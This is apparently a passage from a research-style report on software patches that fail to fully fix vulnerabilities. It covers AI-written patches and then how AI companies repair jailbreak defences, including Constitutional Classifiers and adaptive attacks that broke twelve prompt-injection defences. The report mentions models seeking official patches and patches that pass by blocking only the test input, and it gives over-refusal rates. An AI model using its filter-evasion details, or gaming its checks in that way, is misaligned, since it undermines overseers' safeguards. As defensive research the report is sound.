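The studies also disagree about memory errors. In Woo and colleagues' sample, developers reworked nearly 10% of the C and C++ patches, a far higher share than in other languages, and most serious memory errors occur in C and C++. But in Qi and colleagues' data, C and C++ make up similar shares of single-patch fixes (36%) and multi-patch fixes (38%). Reading beyond the end of a buffer ranks second among vulnerabilities with a single patch and fourth among those with several. Writing beyond the end ranks sixth and fifth, respectively.

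Most of Woo and colleagues' reworked patches came from three C projects, so their result may partly reflect how those projects work. Qi and colleagues' ranking is also a poor test, because it mixes faulty fixes with harmless extra commits. The vulnerability types that rise most in the ranking need changes in several places. For example, information exposure climbs from ninth to second, and Qi and colleagues explain that to fix it, developers often have to tighten access control and change how the program handles sensitive data.

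In Yomtov's count at Terra Security, SSRF and prototype pollution, which neither study emphasises, were far more common among broken fixes than among CVE records overall. Prototype pollution is a JavaScript flaw in which an attacker changes the default properties that many objects share. Developers usually respond to both flaws with a list of blocked inputs, and the Roundcube case shows how that can fail. Researchers may also try these fixes first because another spelling of a blocked input is easy to test, which could explain some of the difference.

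Woo and colleagues' figures are still the most useful for comparing types, because they show what share of each type's patches were reworked. But none of the studies gives a reliable failure rate by type that excludes harmless commits.

### Whether haste is to blame

These studies do not test whether haste causes faulty fixes, though it is an obvious explanation. Qi and colleagues list "pressure for rapid incident response" among the factors behind multiple patches but give no data on it. Liu and colleagues do not measure how long developers spent on the first fix.

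The evidence that time pressure causes first fixes to fail is mixed. Log4j fits this explanation well. But SharePoint's incomplete fixes came in a scheduled monthly update, and Microsoft says the emergency updates that followed fully protect customers. Roundcube's developers had at least four weeks between one fix and the next, and people kept finding new bypasses. The high failure rate of fixes for flaws in the KEV catalog doesn't settle the question, because those fixes also get more scrutiny.

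Inexperience does not seem to be the main problem either. A senior member of the project, typically a founder or core developer, wrote the first patch in almost all of Qi and colleagues' cases where that patch introduced a new vulnerability. Senior developers may write most of the security fixes, so this does not mean they make more mistakes.

To test whether haste makes first fixes fail, a researcher would need to know when the developers learned of each flaw, which public records often leave out. The researcher would also need to compare quick and slow fixes for similar flaws in similar projects, because simple flaws take less time to repair. Reviewers would have to examine all the fixes equally closely, because attacked flaws get more scrutiny afterwards.

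Even if haste causes more failures, releasing a fix quickly may still be the right decision. Log4j 2.15.0 was incomplete, but the remaining gap (CVE-2021-45046) affected only certain non-default configurations. For everyone else, waiting for a better fix would have meant more days exposed to the original attack.

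## Testing whether a software fix is complete

Developers can test a fix before they release it, and anyone who has the program can test it afterwards. *PoCo* (2025), a paper on generating exploits automatically, explains that a correct patch has to block every path to the flaw, while an exploit needs only one. One successful attack therefore proves that a fix is incomplete, but the fix may still be incomplete if an attack fails.

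The table lists the main checks from weakest to strongest, but the order is rough because the checks catch different faults. Regression tests, for instance, mainly catch regressive fixes.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the proof of concept | The known attack no longer works | Other ways to reach the flaw; broken features |
| Regression tests | The tested features still work | Features without tests; usually the vulnerability itself |
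| Review by the person who reported the flaw | Someone who knows the attack found no way around the fix | Anything the reviewer did not think of |
| Searching for similar code | No close copies of the vulnerable code remain | The same mistake written differently |
| Fuzzing around the change | No generated input caused a crash in the time allowed | Rare inputs; flaws that do not cause a crash |
| Formal proof | No input can break a stated rule | A badly chosen rule; code outside the proof |

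### Rerunning the proof of concept

The simplest check is to confirm that the proof-of-concept attack works on the old version and fails on the repaired one. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a stricter form, in which the tester also removes the patch and confirms that the attack works again. This makes it less likely that something other than the patch stopped the attack. An AI system wrote patches for 23 flaws, and all 23 passed. The researchers do not treat this as a measure of general correctness, and they relied on the system's own record of the results instead of rerunning the tests.

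An attack can also fail because the program did not build, a file was missing or the test ran out of time. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. If inconclusive runs counted as blocked, a patch that only broke the test would look like a successful fix.

The paper gives an example of a fix that passes this check but is still incomplete. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives such as zip files. If an archive contained a file named ../escape.txt, where the two dots mean the parent folder, the library would write it outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's full path starts with the chosen folder's path.

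This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared characters, not folder names. If the chosen folder is /tmp/x/target, a file named ../target_EVIL/f ends up at /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which passes the check because it starts with /tmp/x/target. More than nine years later, the developers changed the check to require a separator, such as a slash, after the chosen folder's name.

### Attacks that still work on patched versions

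Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reran proofs of concept on a large scale in *x.js*. The x.js collection contains 1,616 advisories for packages that run on Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. The advisories cover prototype pollution, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder, as in plexus-utils) and two kinds of injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command or as program code.

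Each advisory has at least one proof of concept. Many came from GitHub's advisory database or the security company Snyk. Where neither source had one, an AI agent wrote it.

A badly written proof of concept can give a false result. For example, if it is meant to trick a package into creating a file but creates the file itself, the attack will seem to work even on a fully repaired package. Afonso and colleagues used automated analysis to flag attacks that could have produced the effect directly or whose final check already passed before the attack began. They read 100 of the proofs of concept that passed every analysis, and all 100 were valid.

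Afonso and colleagues had a patched version for 947 of the advisories. They could test 906 of these versions, and the attack still worked on 94 (10.4%) and failed on 812. The other 41 would not install or were no longer available. The researchers class those 41 as invalid patches too, but a version that could not be tested is no evidence about its fix.

Some of the 94 cases probably don't involve a faulty fix. The advisory may list the wrong version, with a sound fix arriving one release later. A user who stops at the listed version is still exposed, though.

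The testing method could also have produced some false alarms. Afonso and colleagues describe all 94 as versions that an advisory lists as patched. But where an advisory named no version, their method was to search the project's history for commits with words such as "fix" and "sanitize", which could lead to the wrong commit. The proofs of concept for 14% of the advisories in the collection had not passed the test for faked effects, and some of the 94 may come from those advisories.

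Afonso and colleagues ran the 94 attacks on the latest release of each package to find fixes that had clearly failed. Two packages were still exploitable, although every advisory for them lists the latest release as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000. They are reporting both flaws privately and have not published the packages' names.

If an attack works on the earlier release but fails on the latest one, the advisory may have named the wrong version, or the developers may have written a follow-up fix or rewritten the code for another reason. The test cannot distinguish these cases, so the share of fixes that failed against their own proof of concept is somewhere between 0.2% (two of 906) and 10.4%. Li and Paxson's 7.4% for incomplete fixes falls within this range, but the comparison is loose because the test misses fixes like the one in plexus-utils,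 which blocked the reported attack but not a slightly different one.

### Regression tests and expert review

Regression tests check whether features that worked before a fix still work. The first fix for CVE-2018-7191, a Linux flaw, rejected valid device names, and a test that created a device with an ordinary name could have exposed the error. Tests sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, so Iranmanesh and colleagues also run them on the unpatched program and attribute a failure to the patch only if the two programs' results differ.

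A project's own tests cover only part of what the program does. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on 877 patches that automated systems wrote for ordinary bugs and that had passed an initial set of tests. When researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. They then used differential testing, running each patched program and a version with a reference fix on the same inputs and comparing the results. This flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests.

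A different result is not always wrong, since a bug can have more than one acceptable fix. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

An expert reviewer traces the attack back to its cause, then judges whether the patch repairs that cause or only protects the place where the program crashed. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such reviews as usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities now waiting for a fix. The person who reported the flaw is an obvious reviewer, because they already have a working attack that they can vary. But they may have noticed only one way to reach the flaw, in which case a second reviewer is useful. In the Electron case, Doyensec found the missing entry in the list of forbidden options by reviewing the released code.

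### Searching for similar code

Developers who have fixed a mistake can search for it elsewhere. Programs called clone detectors automate this by turning the patch into a pattern and looking for code that matches the unpatched version.

Qi and colleagues tested two clone detectors on vulnerabilities that developers had patched in several places. They gave each detector the first patch and counted how many of the other places it found. The better one, FIRE, found 52%, compared with 90% in an earlier test on general cases of copied code. The other, ReDebug, found 17%, down from 38%. False alarms were rare, at about 5% for FIRE and less than 1% for ReDebug. The detectors probably missed so many places because the vulnerable code differed more from place to place than ordinary copies do. Most of these vulnerabilities involved different branches or projects, so the test is weaker evidence of how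 well the detectors work when a developer fixes one function and misses the same flaw in a nearby one.

Even without close copies, a package may contain other mistakes of the same type. Afonso and colleagues found that 125 of 278 advisories from 2026, or 45%, were for a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. They counted only cases in which the earlier patch had blocked the proof of concept for the earlier flaw. The share was at most 10% in every year up to 2024. One project, OpenClaw, accounts for much of the increase, but the 2026 share is still 34% without it.

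These advisories may concern unrelated code, so they are not a count of failed fixes. In established libraries, the median gap since the previous advisory of the same type was 2.8 years. Developers could have added new code with new mistakes in that time, but some of the mistakes may have existed before the previous advisory.

### Fuzzing and formal proof

To fuzz a fix, a tester usually starts with the proof of concept and uses a program to generate thousands of variants of it. Some variants may still crash the patched software even though the original attack no longer does. Fuzzing misses faults that do not cause a crash, such as when a patch discards valid data.

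Much of the evidence on how well such testing works comes from AI-written patches, because researchers can generate many of them for flaws whose correct fix they know. Meta (2025) tested several models on 113 crashes in C and C++ programs as part of AutoPatchBench, a set of tests for automated repair. Each model produced a patch that built and stopped the original crash for about 60% of the crashes. That share fell to between 5% and 11% when the patch also had to pass ten minutes of fuzzing and a differential test against the developers' own fix.

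Meta then asked security experts to judge 44 of one model's patches, all of which had passed the fuzzing. They rejected 39. The differential test had caught 32 of those 39 and accepted all five good patches. But the test needs a correct fix for comparison, so a developer facing a new vulnerability cannot use it this way. The models were much older than today's, and the tool that wrote the patches could change only one function at a time, so the results are a better measure of the checks than of current AI systems.

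Formal methods can cover every input instead of a sample. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes tools that use a solver, a program that either finds values that meet a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. For CVE-2012-0038, the Linux flaw with the negative count, a developer could use a solver to search for a count above the maximum that passes the first fix's check. The solver would return a number such as 4,294,967,295, which the program stored as −1. After the follow-up fix, it would find no such number. Random testing would probably have caught this error too, since about half of all possible counts passed the faulty check.

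A proof can show that code follows a rule, but the rule itself may be wrong. In plexus-utils, for example, a developer might have written the rule that a file's path must start with the same characters as the chosen folder's path. A solver would then have proved that the faulty 2016 check followed the rule.

Someone has to write such a rule for each flaw, and the number of cases a solver must consider grows quickly with the size of the program. Proof is therefore most practical for small components, such as a single check. No general method can always decide whether two programs behave the same, so Meta accepts that its differential test will sometimes be wrong.

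### Models that label code as vulnerable

A quicker approach would be to have a machine-learning model check whether the repaired code is still vulnerable. Qi and colleagues tested seven such models on incomplete fixes. They took functions that developers had changed in the final fix and labeled the version before that fix vulnerable and the version after it safe, which produced 738 vulnerable samples and 556 safe ones. All seven models scored below 50% accuracy.

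| Model | Accuracy | Vulnerable samples labelled vulnerable | Safe samples labelled safe | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 45.4% | 10.2% | 92.4% | 51.3% |
| PDBERT | 45.3% | 10.3% | 91.9% | 51.1% |
| UniXcoder | 45.4% | 13.8% | 87.4% | 50.6% |
| VulBERTa | 43.0% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| LineVul | 43.7% | 2.9% | 98.2% | 50.5% |
| Devign | 43.6% | 63.2% | 33.8% | 48.5% |
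| ReVeal | 48.9% | 50.2% | 48.2% | 49.2% |

Qi and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, but the accuracy figures depend on the mix of samples. A model that labelled everything safe would score 43%, which is almost exactly what VulBERTa did, while one that labelled everything vulnerable would score 57%. The last column removes the effect of the mix, so a coin toss would score 50% there, and all seven models did about as well as that. The accuracy figures for Devign and ReVeal are also consistent with a test set in which only a third of the samples were vulnerable, so they may not be comparable with those for the other five models.

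Qi and colleagues examined the errors and found that the models often gave a function the same label before any fix, after the incomplete fix and after the final one. A security patch usually changes only a small part of a function, so the three versions look almost identical. The follow-up fix for the negative count added one word, which is unlikely to change the answer of a model that has learned what vulnerable functions generally look like.

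The training data probably made this worse for the models that label most code safe. Only about 3% of the training samples were vulnerable, so a model could do well in training by rarely labeling code vulnerable. Even on ordinary vulnerabilities, CodeBERT found only 38.5% of the vulnerable samples.

Qi and colleagues left out large language models because the models might have seen the public fixes during training. The result therefore does not apply to current AI systems, which can run and attack a program as well as read its code.

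### 1Password's test of AI-written patches

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of two large language models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The company, which makes a password manager, chose six vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, ActiveMQ, Exim, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. They had been disclosed so recently that the models were unlikely to have learned the official fixes in training. Fixing each one required changes in several places.

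The researchers wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability and used three software set-ups. They asked each model for 20 patches with every combination of prompt and set-up, or 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in total. Some prompts deliberately misstated the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, since developers often receive reports with such mistakes. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

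1Password reports the figures in the first two rows of the table below and a combined 53.9% for the other three. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) gives the third and fourth rows, and the last row is 53.9% minus those two.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
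| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new vulnerability | About 2.4% |

News reports used different definitions of success. CyberScoop gives a success rate of 47%, which is close to the first two rows combined.

By Underhill's account, 37.5% of the patches that fixed the Spring AI flaw were also fragile. The flaw let an attacker's text reach a component that could run it as code. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often added backslashes or similar marks to certain characters in the text, which is a form of blocklist.

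Keith Hoodlet, who led the research, told Underhill that only about 17% of the cleanly fixed patches dealt with the root cause. The figures fit better if he meant 17% of all patches, because removing 37.5% of the 26.0% leaves about 16%.

Wrong guidance lowered the average. According to 1Password, 31% of patches were clean fixes when the prompt contained only correct information, and 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. Underhill gives success rates of 65.0% with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. His rates probably include patches that changed other behaviour. If so, 1Password's comparison may mix two definitions of success and understate the harm from wrong guidance. The models often followed wrong instructions even after running the code produced evidence against them.

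These results do not give a general failure rate for AI-written patches. The six vulnerabilities were difficult, and success varied widely between them, so running thousands of attempts does not make up for testing so few flaws. 1Password also acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default tool settings may have hurt the models' performance.

The results also cannot be fairly compared with Li and Paxson's 11% rate of faulty fixes by developers. Li and Paxson studied fixes that projects had accepted, and counted one as faulty only if someone later corrected it. The AI-written patches were unreviewed drafts, and the graders searched each one for faults. A fair comparison would need human developers to fix the same six flaws under the same conditions.

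### Patches that block one attack but not the next

AI agents often receive the attack they have to stop. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test on 63 real crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each agent got the program's code, the input that caused the crash and the crash log. If the patch is then tested only with that input, an agent can pass by blocking that input alone.

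*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, reports that judging patches only by the proof of concept inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. Only about 55% of the patches that passed this check also passed the stronger checks. About one in four fixes appeared to be copies of the developers' own patches that the model had memorised.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that attacks its own patches. One AI agent writes a working attack, a second writes a patch that blocks it, and the first then looks for a way around the patch. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block the new attack as well. The agents cannot edit each other's work, so that the second agent cannot pass by deleting the attack. The process stops after four rounds or when the first agent finds no bypass.

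They tried this on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first round, the agent bypassed a patch that had already blocked the original attack in 41 cases (41%). It succeeded in 37%, 53% and 50% of the second, third and fourth rounds, although only eight cases reached the fourth. The system did not check whether each bypass was different from earlier attacks, so 41% may be somewhat too high. A patch that the agent failed to bypass within its limits may still be incomplete.

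The researchers tested the final patches with a separate set of attacks, which they wrote by hand and hid from the agents. The official fix blocked only some of these attacks. The table shows the average share of the attacks that each kind of patch blocked.

| Patch | Attacks that the official fix blocks (101 vulnerabilities) | Attacks that the official fix leaves open (40 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|
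| Official fix | 100%, by definition | 0%, by definition |
| AI-written patch, one attempt | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| AI-written patch after rounds of attack | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Although the AI-written patches missed some attacks that the developers' patches had stopped, they blocked many others that had got past the developers. The extra rounds raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09.

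The right-hand column also shows that human developers' official fixes seem to have left a gap in 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities (about 40%), far above Li and Paxson's 7.4% for incomplete fixes. The 101 were not a random sample, and Iranmanesh and colleagues call the gaps candidates, so some may not matter in practice. But developers later closed 14 of the gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for gaps, while Li and Paxson counted later corrections. The higher rate therefore supports the view that code histories miss many incomplete fixes, though it cannot show how many.

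In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of those wins, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. The agents continued from one round to the next, so the rounds were not independent. The total may also include patches that never stopped the original attack, so it doesn't show how often attackers got around patches that did.

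### Better results for AI-written patches

AI systems do much better on some other tests. PatchEval's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers 230 vulnerabilities. In results added in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 193 (84%) and GPT-5.5 fixed 187 (81%). GPT-5.5's 81% is far above the 26% in 1Password's test, which used a model of the same generation.

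Much of this gap probably comes from 1Password's choice of six vulnerabilities that needed complex repairs. The models may also have seen some of PatchEval's official fixes in training, because the benchmark has been public since November 2025. PatchEval's scores come from automated tests, which can miss the side effects and fragile repairs that 1Password's graders looked for.

Tests can also be too strict. PatchEval revised some of its tests in 2026 because they were tied too closely to one way of fixing the flaw and had rejected patches that worked.

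Adapting an existing fix to another version of a program seems easier than writing a new one. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the AI tool PortGPT produced a patch that blocked the proof of concept and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases. The researchers chose cases with a working build, a proof of concept and a test, which many real vulnerabilities lack.

Some AI-assisted fixes have already reached users. Afonso and colleagues found that developers credited an AI system in 12 of the 245 patches they could measure for advisories from 2026, up from three in 2025 and none before. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers don't have to disclose that they used AI. The credited patches were about the same size as the others, but there is no comparison of how often the two groups failed.

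Anthropic told 1Password that people can now generate patches faster than they can verify them. It recommended running the patched program as well as inspecting the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

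## How AI mitigations are changed and how often they fail again

When a company learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain the model or a filter, rewrite the model's instructions, restrict a tool or ban the people responsible. AI companies don't publish histories of these changes as open-source projects do, so outsiders can't calculate how often the first change fails. The best evidence comes from published defences that other researchers later attacked, and from safeguards that testers kept attacking while the developers changed them.

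The terms for faulty software fixes apply fairly well to AI mitigations. A mitigation is incomplete if the reported jailbreak, or a modified version of it, still works. It is regressive if it makes the model worse at something else, most often by making it refuse harmless requests.

### From report to retest

Reports of jailbreaks come from users, the company's own monitoring and red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, lists the next steps as reproducing the jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again.

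To reproduce a jailbreak, testers run it on the current system and check that the answers are really harmful. They also try it on other requests to see whether it is universal, meaning that it works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI treats universal jailbreaks as the most urgent. A serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new trick for each exchange would make slow progress.

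Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, which limits the harm they can do. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, and the best one it found barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first had a 10.0% success rate on these tasks. The rate fell to 0% after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

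That last test is like rerunning a proof of concept on patched software. If the model passes, this jailbreak no longer works, but a modified one still might. OpenAI also uses old jailbreaks as regression tests. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company tested its next model, GPT-6 Astra, against all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and began a new round of attacks. It also runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new reports.

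### Choosing what to change

Companies rarely say how long each kind of change takes. The table puts the quickest first, judging by how much work each one involves.

| Change | Work involved | What it may break |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict or ban an account | Identifying the user | Legitimate researchers may lose access |
| Rewrite the instructions | Editing and testing a text | The model may apply the new rule too widely, or ignore it |
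| Restrict a tool or require approval | Changing a setting or a policy | Tasks that need the tool stop or wait for a person |
| Retrain a filter | Collecting examples, training, and checking harmless traffic | Harmless requests that resemble the attack |
| Retrain the model | A new round of training and a full set of safety tests | Refusals and abilities in unrelated areas |

Changing a model's instructions can be quick because it requires no training. OpenAI uses instructions to tell a model when it must ask the user for confirmation, partly so that it can update these rules quickly.

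Acting against accounts is also quick but imprecise. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests or suspend it. The company calls these measures a "coarse tool" because its automated systems may flag people who are using the model to defend computers.

Filters take longer to repair, and a repaired filter may not work for the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol has filters that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. These numbers follow different patterns in each model, so OpenAI has to train and tune the filters separately for each one.

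Retraining the model can have the widest side effects. OpenAI's scores for biology requests, which measure the model without its filters, both rose and fell between releases.

| Model | Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
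| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused 30% of the harmless requests, twice GPT-5.2's rate. By GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongful refusals had dropped to about 1%, but the two safety scores had slipped. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the table doesn't show the effect of any single change.

Handling unsafe requests well doesn't always conflict with answering harmless ones. OpenAI claims in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI expected that at launch Astra's safeguards would interfere with legitimate work more than it would like.

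### Updating a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that every defence will eventually fail. They note that attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release. They suggest watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a perfect defence.

They tested this with six known kinds of jailbreak on three language models, each protected by a filter on the user's input. One successful example of each kind is not enough to train a filter, so they had another language model write 1,000 imitations of each, making various harmful requests. They then trained the filter on the imitations along with harmless requests.

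This was the best of the five methods tested. With one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. For modified attacks that were new to the filter, the reduction was 93.6%, so about 64 of every 1,000 that succeeded before the update would still succeed afterwards. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

Without the imitations, the retrained filter let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. In another method, a language model wrote text patterns to block. This also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but much less well on modified ones. Electron's list of forbidden options had a similar weakness.

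Peng and colleagues prepared the modified attacks in advance, so nobody studied the updated filter to try to beat it. They warn that attackers who know the method might design jailbreaks around it. The approach also depends on the company noticing an attack quickly, and on the attacker not doing serious harm before the update. It therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges better than misuse where one answer is enough to cause harm.

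### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented filters are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals.

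The researchers made training data by having a model without safety training write requests and answers for each category. They translated and paraphrased these and combined them with known jailbreaks. Another process generated new attacks, and outside contractors supplied harmless text. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution and generate new training data.

The system has an input filter and an output filter. The output filter scores the model's answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop the answer midway.

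Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them were active. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

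The prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped over 95% of a set of prepared jailbreak attempts, while the model without filters stopped 14%.

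However, the bounty participants had not attacked this second version, so the 2025 results came from two systems, one that withstood thousands of hours of human attack and another that was practical to use.

### The 2026 redesign

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the 2025 design that refused very few harmless requests. This time the red-teamers got through, finding 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. The researchers defined these as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the usual detail. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find.

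The old design's output filter checked the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that looked harmless on their own but were harmful in context. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that checks the question and answer together, which it calls an exchange classifier. This took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers next tried using a filter that needs less compute to check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better filter.

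In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. For each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations to score how harmful the exchange appears to be. The model produces these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange. The final score is then

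0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In the final version, the probe passed about 5.5% of a month's real traffic to the classifier.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Cost relative to the 2025 design |
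|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is that the final version needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the reduction seems to have come from tuning the old design better.

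The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. Even if the first and last versions were equally robust, a gap this large in the last one's favour would arise by chance about one time in seven. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty payments partway through.

This is the closest thing to a published history of one mitigation and its follow-ups, although Cunningham and colleagues present the earlier versions as steps in development. People eventually found universal jailbreaks for each of the first three versions. Red-teamers found four for the 2025 design and one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

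Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This result does not rule one out, since outside experts broke the two-stage version after bounty participants had failed to.

The attacks on the 2025 design also made the model perform worse. In tests of two such attacks, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model. OpenAI's automated search later found a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that did almost no damage, though in a different field and against different safeguards.

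### Published defences under adaptive attack

Image-recognition researchers had already learned not to trust a defence's first test. Reviews in 2018 and 2020 showed that researchers could often defeat defences against manipulated images by adapting known attacks to each defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Many test a new defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or with an automated attack not adapted to that defence. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The original evaluations had found near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

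The researchers' automated attacks generate a prompt, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

| What the defence changes | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Instructions | RPO | 96% to 98% |
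| The model's training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| The model's training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

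Nasr and colleagues mostly used each defence's original test, so the rates are not comparable between defences. The difference between each defence's old and new results is more informative. Attackers' reported success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections, but the adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting.

Nasr and colleagues tried both the automated search and human participants on a selection of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

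The 12 defences are general ones, mostly from research papers, rather than repairs for specific reported jailbreaks, so these figures are not failure rates for first fixes in products. Nasr and colleagues chose the defences to cover a range of techniques, not at random. They also tested each one separately, while a company usually combines several and can ban an account after repeated attempts. An attack success rate of 90% means that attacks reached 90% of their goals against one defence, not that 90% of defences fail.

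The different ways of counting also explain why Constitutional Classifiers seem so much stronger. The final version had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.0005%. Nasr and colleagues count only whether an attack eventually reached its goal, not how many attempts failed along the way. They consider a defence broken if any adaptive attack defeats it, and by that standard the final version is broken too.

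Some of the difference is probably real, though. Anthropic's filters cover a narrow range of topics and are built from much larger models than most of the filters in the table. An attacker also has to get detailed answers to most of a list of questions, which is harder than making a model take one forbidden action.

The main lesson for someone repairing a product is that testing a new filter only on known jailbreaks before release is not enough. The filter may block nearly all of them and still be an incomplete mitigation.

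### How much effort a jailbreak takes

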